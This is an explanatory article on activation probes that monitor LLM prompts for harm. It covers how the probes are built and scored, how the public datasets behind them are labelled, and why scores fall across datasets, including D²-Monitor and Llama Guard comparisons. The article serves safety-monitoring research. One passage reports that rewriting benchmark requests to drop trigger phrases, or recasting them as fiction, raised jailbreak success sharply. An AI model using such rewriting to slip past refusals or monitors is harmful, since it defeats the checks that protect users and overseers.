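# Safety probes trained on public benchmarks: how well they detect harm on other datasets, and what they cost

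## Safety probes and how their detection is scored

A safety probe is a small classifier that detects harmful content from the internal activity of a large language model (LLM). When an LLM processes a prompt, it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, which it uses to predict the next word. These vectors contain much information about the prompt's subject, and a classifier with a few thousand weights can often use them to separate requests for help with a crime from requests for help with homework. Companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training, so a second check on every request is worth having if it costs little.

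Probes take little compute, and some already run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude to flag potential misuse in real time. However, much of the published evidence comes from a few public datasets of labelled prompts, and it is less clear how well probes that score well on those datasets work on other prompts.

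### From a prompt to a flag

The LLM cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The probe's designer picks one layer, often near the middle, and takes the vectors it computes. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, each vector has 5,376 numbers, and a prompt of 50 tokens yields 50 vectors at the chosen layer.

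Prompts differ in length and a simple classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the next step, pooling, turns the many vectors into one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, take the plain average over tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The common alternative is to keep only the activation at the last token. In most LLMs a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses the activation at the last prompt token, just before the model answers, in its probes for trivia questions, and averages activations over the tokens of the model's reply in other probes.

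A linear probe then computes a single score:

$$s = w \cdot z + b$$

The vector $w$ holds one learned weight for each entry of $z$, and $b$ is a learned constant. A sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The monitor flags the prompt if $p$ is above a threshold. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the weights and the constant as defining a flat surface that divides the space of activations in two. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags prompts whose activations fall on one side of this surface and passes the rest.

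To find $w$ and $b$, a developer needs prompts with labels, $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless. The LLM itself stays frozen, a condition that *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) builds into its definition of an activation probe. The developer runs each prompt through the LLM, stores the pooled vector, and fits the weights to minimise the average of

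$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A harmful prompt that gets $p = 0.9$ adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that gets $p = 0.01$ adds 4.6. Any direction in activation space that separates harmful examples from harmless ones will lower the loss, whether or not it represents harm. If most of the harmful examples in a dataset are role-play and most of the harmless ones are not, a direction that tracks role-play will lower it too.

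Because the probe is linear, scoring the average activation gives the same result as scoring every token separately and averaging the scores. (Oldfield and colleagues write their probe the first way and Kramár and colleagues the second.) The probe can therefore miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose that the ten tokens of a harmful passage score +20 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is 3.2 and the probability is 0.96. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with the same harmful passage, the average is −0.79 and the probability is 0.31, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

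A probe can also run while the model is still writing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from the same linear formula but apply it at each token of an exchange between user and assistant, so the system can react before the answer is complete. During training they average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, because otherwise a single token with an unusually high activation could get an entire harmless exchange flagged.

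### Larger probes and LLM-based monitors

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary. An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network) puts at least one layer of learned non-linear units between the activations and the score:

$$s = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,z)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this small step is enough to let the boundary bend.

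An attention probe changes the pooling instead. It replaces the plain average with a weighted one and computes the weights from the activations themselves, so a few telling tokens can count for more than hundreds of dull ones. In its simplest form,

$$s = \sum_{t} a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}$$

where training sets both $q$, which determines how much each token matters, and $v$, which determines what each token contributes to the score. Kramár and colleagues use several such pairs in parallel and pass the activations through a small MLP first.

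An LLM-based monitor is a separate language model that takes the text of a prompt or reply and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Some developers write instructions for a general-purpose model, while others fine-tune a model for the job. Meta did the latter with Llama Guard, which is prompted with a standard template to check the text against a list of hazard categories and then answer "safe" or "unsafe".

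The case for probes over LLM-based monitors is mostly that they need less computation. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking all traffic with a second LLM of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed to produce its response, so it adds only its own arithmetic, which for a linear probe is one multiplication per entry of the activation vector. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a standalone classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no extra computation.

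Developers can combine classifiers in a cascade, where one that uses little compute checks every input and passes the doubtful ones to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe for the first stage and a combination of a probe and an LLM-based classifier for the second. They report that the cascade used less than one-fortieth of the compute needed to run their LLM-based classifier on every exchange. In a trial, the cascade flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

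*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that text-based monitors are easier to reuse across models than activation monitors such as probes, which depend on how a particular version of a model arranges its internal representations. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to train new probes for each of the four LLMs they monitored. A single copy of Llama Guard could serve all four, but it needed a separate model call for every request. A company with many models might reasonably prefer one shared monitor like Llama Guard.

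### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that somebody tests a monitor on 100 prompts, 20 of them harmful and 80 harmless, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 false positives (FP) | 72 true negatives (TN) | 80 |

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 88%, but a monitor that never flags anything would get 80% on the same prompts.

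Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor catches, TP/(TP + FN), which in this example is 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, TP/(TP + FP), here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false rejection rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that the monitor wrongly flags, FP/(FP + TN), here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision and the false rejection rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. In this example, the same eight false alarms make up a third of all flags but a tenth of harmless prompts.

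The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the table, this gives an F1 of 32/44, or 0.73. The formula doesn't include true negatives, so F1 wouldn't change if the monitor correctly let through a thousand more harmless prompts.

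Macro-F1 also counts the safe examples that the probe correctly classifies as safe. It is the plain average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the safe class. For the safe class, precision is 72/76 and recall is 72/80, which gives an F1 of 0.92 and a macro-F1 of 0.83. The same hundred decisions therefore score 0.73 on harmful-class F1 and 0.83 on macro-F1. Oldfield and colleagues report harmful-class F1 and Liu and colleagues report macro-F1, but both label the column "F1". Their results can't be compared until they are converted to the same measure, because identical detection performance can produce different scores.

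All of these numbers depend on the threshold. If a stricter threshold reduced the true positives from 16 to 12 and the false positives from 8 to 2, precision would rise to 86% and the false rejection rate would drop to 2.5%, but the monitor would miss eight harmful prompts instead of four. F1 would barely change, from 0.73 to 0.71, even though a company worried about angry customers and a company worried about weapons would judge the change very differently. Oldfield and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 throughout, while Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on validation data, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

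AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the monitor ranks prompts, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level, the baseline that *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses for its probes. The 100 prompts above form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. In 1,152 of them the monitor flagged the harmful prompt and passed the harmless one, so it ranked them correctly, and in 32 it did the reverse. In the other 416, both prompts fell on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher, so AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. A working monitor still needs a threshold, which a developer can't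 determine from AUROC.

### The same dataset or another one

A score also depends on where the test prompts come from. The source dataset is the one a developer trains a monitor on, and the target dataset is the one the developer tests it on. In intra-dataset evaluation, these are the same dataset, split so that no test prompt appears in training. In cross-dataset evaluation, the monitor is trained on one or more datasets and tested on a different one. For intra-dataset evaluation, Liu and colleagues train and test on WildGuardMix, a large dataset with many adversarial prompts, and separately on ToxicChat, which consists of prompts from real users. For cross-dataset evaluation, they train on WildGuardMix and test on ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation.

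Intra-dataset evaluation, in which a probe is trained and tested on separate parts of one dataset, can rule out plain memorisation of the training prompts but not much else. The two parts share their sources, their style and their annotators' idea of what counts as harmful, so a probe that relies on any of these will do well on both. None of these carry over to the prompts people type into a deployed chatbot.

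Researchers who have tested probes across datasets describe the results differently. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, tested them on three other datasets, and concluded that performance carried over relatively well. Liu and colleagues used the same source dataset and two of the same targets, but LLMs of a different design, and found that every probe method they tried degraded sharply. The two papers share three authors. Kramár and colleagues, working with Google's data on cyberattacks, call probes fragile when the inputs change.

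A lower score on a new dataset may mean that the probe fails to recognise harm in unfamiliar wording, or that the new dataset's annotators defined harm differently. Oldfield and colleagues mainly give the second explanation for their probes' false alarms, such as flagging a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels as harmless. It is therefore unclear whether a high score on a public benchmark shows that a probe detects harm in inputs from elsewhere, or only that it has learned one dataset's patterns and one group's labelling rules.

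## How public safety datasets are built and labelled

Research on safety probes relies on a few public datasets. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and BeaverTails and also tested them on ToxicChat, OpenAI-Moderation and HarmBench. Liu and colleagues used three of those five datasets. The teams that built them collected different kinds of text for different purposes, and each team used its own definition of harmful text.

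### Five datasets that probe papers use

WildGuardMix has about 86,800 texts for training and 1,700 for testing, including many adversarial prompts. Each text is labelled harmful or harmless. The harm categories go well beyond weapons and crime, and include private information about individuals and social stereotypes.

The training and test parts of WildGuardMix aren't interchangeable. Oldfield and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the training part for validation. Their linear probe on Gemma 3 27B got an F1 of 0.98 on that fifth and 0.88 on the official test part. They used the validation texts to choose settings, which could inflate the first score a little, but probably not by ten points. They don't explain the gap, which could come from near-duplicates inside the training part, or from different sources or different labelling in the two parts.

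ToxicChat has about 5,000 prompts from real users for training and 5,083 for testing. About 7% of the test prompts are labelled toxic. The rates that Oldfield and colleagues publish imply that there are 366 of these, and recall is measured on them alone. If a probe catches around 80% of them, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way.

OpenAI-Moderation is smaller, with 1,680 texts, about 31% of which count as harmful. Some of the texts aren't prompts. Two that Oldfield and colleagues quote read like social media posts, and one of these is a crude joke about going to the gym and then back to bed. A chatbot prompt can be judged by whether the assistant should help, but the gym post contains no request. A probe trained on requests therefore has to classify a kind of text that was rare or absent in its training data.

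HarmBench is a set of harmful requests for testing whether attacks can get a model to comply. Oldfield and colleagues used its 200 "standard" requests and left out those about copyright or with extra context. All 200 are harmful, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would score 100%. For this reason, Hu's *Safety-Flag* balanced harmful and harmless items in a benchmark for content moderators.

The requests in HarmBench are also unusually blatant, as are those in AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful instructions. Phrases like "without getting caught" recur often, although a real shoplifter would have little reason to type them. AdvBench is also repetitive. Over 70% of its entries have a similarity score above 0.9 with another entry, and more than 11% have one above 0.99.

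Chat models react strongly to this trigger language. On the original requests, attacks succeeded about 4% of the time on AdvBench and 11% on HarmBench, where success means an answer that is both harmful and usable. After a language model rewrote the requests to remove the trigger phrases but keep the intent, success rose to about 88% and 81%. The rewriting also moved real people and places into invented settings such as a game world, and fictional framing may get past refusals by itself. The experiment tested chat models, not probes, so it doesn't show that a probe would miss the rewritten requests. But catching 99% of HarmBench shows only that a probe can detect harmful requests that contain trigger language.

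Unlike the other four datasets, BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair. Annotators voted on 14 categories of harm, and a pair counts as unsafe if any category applies. Oldfield and colleagues still trained prompt probes on these labels, which they call a noisy proxy for whether the prompt is harmful.

The noise arises because the probe reads only the question, while the label also depends on the answer. If somebody asks how to poison a neighbour and the model refuses, the pair is labelled safe, but the question is still harmful. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of safety benchmarks, cites evidence that certain benign prompts elicit harmful responses. If one question appears with four different answers and three of the pairs are labelled unsafe, the probe gives all four the same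 score, so it can match at most three of the labels, however much training data it has.

This noise is also systematic. The more often the answering model responds safely to dangerous questions, the more of those questions get a "safe" label. A probe's low score on BeaverTails prompts could therefore reflect the answering model as much as the probe.

### One word, several rules

Datasets that label the same kind of text can define harm differently. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) lists the official categories of several moderation datasets. Nvidia's AEGIS has 13, including profanity and a catch-all called "needs caution". BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics. PKU-SafeRLHF has 19, including copyright, which is not a named category in the other two. A request for the full lyrics of a pop song would probably count as harmful only under the PKU-SafeRLHF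 list.

The labels also come from different sources. Wu and Wei built about 256,000 rows from AEGIS 2.0. Human annotators labelled 43% of them, a jury of LLMs labelled 31%, and the other 26% were synthetic refusals. Where annotators had voted on categories, as in BeaverTails and the first version of AEGIS, Wu and Wei counted a category as violated only if a majority had chosen it and as not violated only if nobody had. They discarded the categories that a minority had chosen. A single harmful-or-harmless label doesn't show those split votes, and a probe that agrees with the minority is marked wrong.

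Hu combined seven safety benchmarks that differed in the type of item to be judged. In one it was a prompt with its response, in another a described action, and in another a statement about a social group. Hu kept each benchmark's own labels rather than imposing one policy on all of them.

Oldfield and colleagues blame clashes like these for most of their probes' false alarms on ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation, where recall was high and precision was low. As evidence, they print six short texts that were labelled harmless but flagged by their non-linear probes, and they consider the flags reasonable. In one text, a user asks for a love story in which the girl dies, and in another, a user asks for a funny paragraph, full of swearing, on why drinking and smoking before a skydive is a bad idea.

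That is hard to accept for the love story. In the same paper, Oldfield and colleagues compare their probes with general-purpose LLMs, which they tell to classify a prompt as unsafe if answering it would break a standard safety policy, for example by giving explicit help with self-harm, serious crime, weapons or hacking. Neutral discussion of a sensitive topic counts as safe. Under this rule, a sad love story is clearly safe, and so is a warning against drunk skydiving.

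The rule seems to be a fair approximation of WildGuardMix's own. Using it, GPT-4o mini got an F1 of 0.866 on the WildGuardMix test set, almost the same as the linear probe's 0.869. If WildGuardMix's annotators would also have labelled the love story harmless, the flag was an ordinary mistake, perhaps triggered by the mention of death. An F1 of 0.866 still leaves plenty of room for disagreement on individual prompts, so this doesn't rule out a clash of rules, but the printed examples fit a failure to detect harm about as well.

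### How relabelling would separate the two explanations

A probe's errors on a target dataset may come from a failure to detect harm or from a difference between the source and target datasets' labelling rules. To find out which, annotators could learn the source dataset's rule and use it to relabel a random sample of the target dataset, without seeing the original labels or the probe's output. Comparing the probe's original decisions with the new labels would show whether most of the errors disappear, which means the rules differed, or remain, which means the probe failed to detect harm.

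The published rates for ToxicChat are detailed enough to show what such a test would involve. The best probe in that comparison was a polynomial one, which adds products of activation entries to the linear score. Its rates imply 301 correctly flagged prompts, 65 misses, 377 false alarms and 4,340 harmless prompts correctly let through. Four of the six printed examples come from ToxicChat. They are roughly 1% of the false alarms there, and Oldfield and colleagues picked them by hand.

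The first row of the table below follows from the published rates. The other rows show hypothetical results of relabelling ToxicChat under WildGuardMix's rule, assuming that every prompt labelled toxic in ToxicChat would also be labelled harmful under that rule.

| Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat's own | 44% | 82% |
| 80% of the false alarms turn out harmful | 89% | 90% |
| 20% of the false alarms turn out harmful | 55% | 85% |
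| 80% of the false alarms turn out harmful, and so do 5% of the prompts the probe let through | 89% | 68% |

In the second row, Oldfield and colleagues' explanation is right, and the probe is much better than its ToxicChat score indicates. In the third row, most of the false alarms are real mistakes. The last row shows why the unflagged prompts need relabelling too, since relabelling only the false alarms could only make the probe look better. A broader rule would also make some unflagged prompts harmful, and each of those would be a new miss. If 5% of the 4,340 changed, that would add 217 misses, enough to lower recall below its original value.

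Labelling 200 of the false alarms would be enough to estimate the share that is harmful to within about six or seven percentage points. Labelling 500 of the unflagged prompts would estimate a harmful share of 5% to within about two points. It is harder to find annotators who can apply WildGuardMix's labelling rule. They should first label some of WildGuardMix's own test prompts, and if they disagree with the existing labels, their labels for ToxicChat would mean little. A classifier trained on WildGuardMix would be a poor substitute for these annotators, because it may have learned the same misleading cues as the probe and would then repeat the probe's mistakes.

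There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind for safety probes. Hu did something similar, having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six benchmarks without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87. With half the items harmful, that means they matched about 142 and 140 of the 150 labels. The result suggests that current models can follow a written labelling rule consistently enough to make the test inexpensive. But the models judged each item by the policy of its own benchmark, so the result doesn't show how many ToxicChat prompts would change label under WildGuardMix's rule. The explanation that Oldfield and colleagues offer therefore remains plausible but untested.

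### The wider supply of datasets

The problems of these five datasets are common. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of LLM-generated text, most often from some version of GPT-3.5. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. ToxicChat does, so its toxic prompts are valuable even though there are only 366 of them. Most of the datasets, 113 of the 144, are only in English.

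Developers increasingly reuse material from old datasets in new ones. Röttger and colleagues found such reuse in 10 of the 43 datasets from 2023 and 34 of the 59 from 2024. Two datasets with different names may therefore contain the same requests, so testing a probe on a different dataset may not test it on unfamiliar data. Wu and Wei, for instance, drew the requests for one of their new datasets from 31 public sources, including WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, HarmBench, AdvBench and ToxicChat. They rewrote the requests, but if a probe were trained on the result and tested on HarmBench, some ideas in the test would still overlap with its training data. Researchers should check where the texts in both datasets came from before calling a test cross-dataset.

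Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of them designed to test language models rather than train monitors. They found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. With pass-or-fail labels, missing a request for a nerve agent lowers a monitor's score as much as missing a rude joke.

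Only 38% of the benchmarks in that review base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and only 34% specify which risks they leave out. If probe datasets are similar, and there is little reason to think they are better, many have no full written rule that annotators could reuse. Anyone relabelling a target dataset by the standard of one of these source datasets would first have to infer that standard from examples.

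Wu and Wei instead criticise existing datasets as either too small or already saturated, meaning that probes do so well on them that there is little left to improve. They tried 26 public datasets, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation, after rejecting another in which more than half the labels leaked between training and test data. They report detailed results for the 14 on which they could also run a simple word-based classifier. On seven of those, a probe trained on just 32 labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more. Wu and Wei wanted to train on up to a million examples, increasing the number in fixed steps, but they could not go beyond about 32,000 on any of the 14 because the next step needed 100,000.

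The researchers wanted to measure how probes improve with more data, and few others need a million labels. Saturation is the more general worry. If 32 examples are enough for an AUROC of 0.90, most reasonable probes will score well, and the dataset can barely distinguish good probes from mediocre ones.

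## Scores within one dataset and across datasets

Oldfield and colleagues' probes scored higher on held-out training prompts from WildGuardMix than on its official test set, both on Gemma 3 27B and on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. With activations from layer 12 of the Llama model, their linear probe got an F1 of 95.5 out of 100 on the held-out prompts and 84.6 on the official test. Their polynomial probe got 97.3 and 84.8, so it led the linear probe by 1.7 points on the held-out prompts but only 0.2 on the official test.

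On the held-out training prompts, the polynomial probe closes more than a third of the gap between the linear probe's score and a perfect score, but on the official test it scores barely higher than the linear probe. Anyone choosing between the two from the held-out scores alone could overestimate the benefit of the polynomial probe's extra weights.

### Two tests inside WildGuardMix

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildGuard* how they built the two parts, which differ in both prompts and labels. The training part has 86,759 rows. About 87% contain prompts that language models were instructed to write, some as plain requests and some disguised as jailbreaks. The rest come from real chats and from older datasets that annotators wrote. A generated prompt's label mostly comes from the instruction, so if the generator was told to write something harmful, the prompt is labelled harmful.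 GPT-4 then checked many of the rows and moved those that didn't fit their intended label.

The official test split has 1,725 prompts, all generated. Three annotators judged each prompt, and the majority decided its label. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55), so a fair number of the prompts were probably hard to label.

A random fifth of the training part therefore measures how well a probe reproduces the training labels on more prompts from the same mix, while the official test measures how well it agrees with people. Rao and colleagues audited 500 of GPT-4's labels for whether the prompt was harmful, and the annotators' majority vote matched 92% of them. If the other training labels are about as good, a probe that reproduced them perfectly would disagree with people on roughly 8% of prompts. This could explain much of the 11-point gap, even if the official test contained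 no unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

Repeated prompts may explain some of the rest. Rao and colleagues paired 17,821 of the generated prompts with both a refusal and a compliant answer, so each of those prompts takes up two rows. Oldfield and colleagues report 86,800 training sequences, which matches the full number of rows. If they split those rows at random and kept the repeats, about a third of their held-out prompts also appeared in training. That would raise every probe's score, probably most of all for a probe with enough weights to memorise prompts. But repeated prompts can't explain all of the rest. If the linear probe got every repeated prompt right and did no better on the others than on the official test, it would score about 90, not 95.5.

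The polynomial probe's lead can grow or shrink between the held-out prompts and the official test. It grew from 0.8 points to 1.4 on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and fell from 1.9 points to almost zero on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. On Qwen, a bilinear probe, which uses only products of pairs of activation entries, beat the linear probe by 1.3 points on the held-out prompts but lost to it by 0.7 on the official test. With 1,725 test prompts, one point is about 17 prompts, so leads this small are weak evidence that one probe is better than another.

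An "intra-dataset" score can thus come from either test. Liu and colleagues report theirs on the official test parts. Their WildGuardMix scores, in the high eighties for most models, therefore don't show that their probes are worse than probes that score 97 on validation data.

### D²-Monitor and its results

Most LLMs write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a reply that is all blanks and fills it in over many rounds, called denoising steps. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest. Each step produces new activations for the whole text, so a probe can take a reading at every step. This gives 32 readings per prompt for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

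D²-Monitor, proposed by Liu and colleagues, runs a linear probe at every denoising step and counts the "hesitation steps", where the score lies close to the decision boundary. If there are few, the monitor classifies the prompt by majority vote of the linear probe's predictions over all steps. If there are many, it passes the prompt to a larger probe, which uses only the steps from the first hesitation step to the last. The larger probe is either an MLP (D²-MLP) or an attention probe that weights denoising steps rather than tokens (D²-TimeAttn).

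The number of hesitation steps seems to identify hard prompts. The linear probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on prompts with at least one hesitation step than on prompts with none, and about 30 points lower on the prompts with the most hesitation steps than on those with the fewest. Of the escalated WildGuardMix prompts, 64% to 88% were adversarial, depending on the model and the version of the monitor, compared with 47% in the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues also tried two measures of the language model's uncertainty about its next tokens, but these separated easy prompts from hard ones less well.

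D²-Monitor differs from an ordinary MLP probe in that its larger probe runs only on escalated prompts and trains only on prompts with hesitation steps. Liu and colleagues tested each change alone on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. On WildGuardMix, an MLP probe trained on and applied to all prompts got a macro-F1 of 87.8. Escalation alone raised this to 88.5, selective training alone to 89.3, and both together to 89.5. On ToxicChat, escalation alone raised the baseline from 87.1 to 88.3, selective training alone to 87.7, and both together to 90.3. The larger gain on ToxicChat comes mostly from combining the two changes, and the paper doesn't claim that either matters more in general.

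In tests within one dataset on four diffusion models, D²-Monitor beat the best other probe every time, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The others included linear, MLP and attention probes and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the steps in order. Liu and colleagues report cross-dataset results for two of the four models.

They also compared D²-Monitor with an LLM-based monitor, Llama-Guard-3-1B. They fine-tuned Llama-Guard on the same training data with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them. The table gives macro-F1 for these two monitors and a linear probe. D²-Monitor and the linear probe both use the activations of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and the linear probe reads their average over all denoising steps.

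| Trained on → tested on | Linear probe | D²-TimeAttn | Fine-tuned Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix → WildGuardMix | 87.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| ToxicChat → ToxicChat | 77.2 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 67.8 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
| WildGuardMix → OpenAI-Moderation | 63.9 | 70.5 | 74.5 |

In the first row, the best and worst monitors are only 2.3 points apart. Disagreement among WildGuardMix's annotators may partly explain this small gap, because it limits how high any monitor can score on their labels. In the third row, where the training data is the same as in the first, the gap is 12.6 points.

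### Transfer loss on ToxicChat

The linear probe's score falls by 19.8 points from the first row to the third, but more than half of that drop is not caused by transfer. ToxicChat differs from WildGuardMix in ways that would lower the score of any linear probe. Even a linear probe trained on ToxicChat scores 77.2 there, which is 10.4 points below the WildGuardMix score.

Transfer loss removes this part by comparing two monitors of the same kind on the same test prompts:

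$$\text{transfer loss} = F(\text{target} \to \text{target}) - F(\text{source} \to \text{target})$$

Both scores use the same prompts, labels, prevalence and metric, and differ only in the training data. The monitor trained on the target dataset shows what that kind of monitor can achieve there, so its score is the right reference for measuring the loss from training on a different dataset.

| Monitor | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix | Transfer loss | Drop from WildGuardMix's own test |
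|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.2 | 67.8 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| D²-TimeAttn | 90.1 | 75.3 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The linear probe has the largest simple drop but the smallest transfer loss, so which monitor looks worst depends on the choice of reference. D²-TimeAttn's transfer loss is about 50% larger than the linear probe's.

A probe can have a small transfer loss and still detect harm poorly. One that guessed at random on every dataset would have no loss. The linear probe loses little because its score within one dataset is already low, and D²-TimeAttn still beats it by 7.5 points on ToxicChat when both train on WildGuardMix. The loss is useful alongside the score, as an estimate of how much the same monitor could improve with better training data.

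That estimate is probably low. The monitors trained on ToxicChat scored higher even though WildGuardMix has 17 times as many training rows, and more ToxicChat data might have widened their lead. But part of the 14.8-point loss may come from differences between the two datasets' labelling rules rather than from a failure to recognise harm.

Liu and colleagues trained no monitor on OpenAI-Moderation, so no such calculation is possible for that dataset. The linear probe's score of 63.9 there could mean that the probe transfers badly, or that no linear probe on this model would do well on the dataset.

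### The comparison with Llama Guard

Within one dataset, D²-TimeAttn and the fine-tuned Llama Guard score almost the same, differing by 0.6 points on WildGuardMix and 0.3 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard leads in the cross-dataset tests, by 5.1 points on ToxicChat and 4.0 on OpenAI-Moderation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM-based monitor does better under transfer. The probe would be a reasonable choice on the intra-dataset scores alone, because it needs no second language model.

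The experiment can't show whether reading text generalises better than reading activations, because the classifiers also differed in size and earlier training. Llama Guard has 1.1 billion parameters, and Meta had already trained it to classify unsafe text before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, while the probes were trained from scratch. Meta's training wasn't enough by itself, since Llama Guard without fine-tuning scored only 60.7 on ToxicChat, below the linear probe trained on WildGuardMix.

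Fine-tuning on WildGuardMix raised Llama Guard's ToxicChat score by almost 20 points. WildGuardMix evidently contains information that helps on real users' prompts, at least for a monitor that can learn it. On OpenAI-Moderation, the same fine-tuning added only 0.9 points, and the share of harmless texts that Llama Guard flagged rose from 26.8% to 32.7%.

Oldfield and colleagues found that a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B beat Llama-Guard-3-8B on WildGuardMix's official test by ten points of F1, 86.9 to 76.9. As they point out, only the probe had been trained on WildGuardMix. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the smaller Llama Guard on WildGuardMix raised its macro-F1 on the same test by 11 points. The metrics and models differ, so the comparison is inexact, but most or all of the probe's lead may have come from training on WildGuardMix.

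### Rankings that change with the training data

Probes lose different amounts under transfer, so intra-dataset scores aren't reliable for choosing among them. On LLaDA-8B-Base, the version of the model without instruction training, an MLP probe trained on ToxicChat scored 84.3 on that dataset and a linear probe 76.3, a lead of 8.0 points. When both were trained on WildGuardMix instead, the MLP probe scored 65.4 on ToxicChat and the linear probe 66.5. These last two scores each vary by about 1.5 points between training runs, so I wouldn't claim that the linear probe is better, but the MLP probe no longer has its 8-point lead.

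The LSTM probe fell even further on the same model, from 86.3 to 66.1. The pattern is milder on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, where the MLP probe's lead over the linear probe shrinks from 9.9 points to 3.3.

A likely reason is that a more flexible probe can fit more of ToxicChat's peculiarities, including its annotators' habits, when it is trained on that dataset but not when it is trained on WildGuardMix. Part of the 8-point lead may also come from the threshold's position rather than a better ranking of prompts. Either way, a developer who picked the MLP probe for its ToxicChat score would be relying on an advantage that depends on having ToxicChat's labels.

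D²-Monitor still ranks first among the probes. After training on WildGuardMix, its better version scores 2.7 to 4.3 points higher than the best other probe across the two models and two target datasets. How much of this lead comes from its design is less certain, because it also had other advantages.

### Target labels and the meaning of "unseen"

A developer can change two settings of D²-Monitor after training: the margin within which a step counts as hesitation, and the number of hesitation steps that triggers escalation. For tests within one dataset, Liu and colleagues chose both settings on data from the training set. For tests across datasets, they considered the old margin unusable because the data had shifted, so they searched for a new pair of settings on a labelled validation split of the target dataset. Among the pairs that scored close to the best, they chose the one that used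 the fewest weights on average.

The monitor that scored 75.3 used ToxicChat labels to set only two numbers, and the search for those numbers excluded the test prompts. The rival probes used settings chosen on WildGuardMix, and Llama Guard got no ToxicChat labels either, so Llama Guard's 5.1-point lead over the monitor may be an underestimate.

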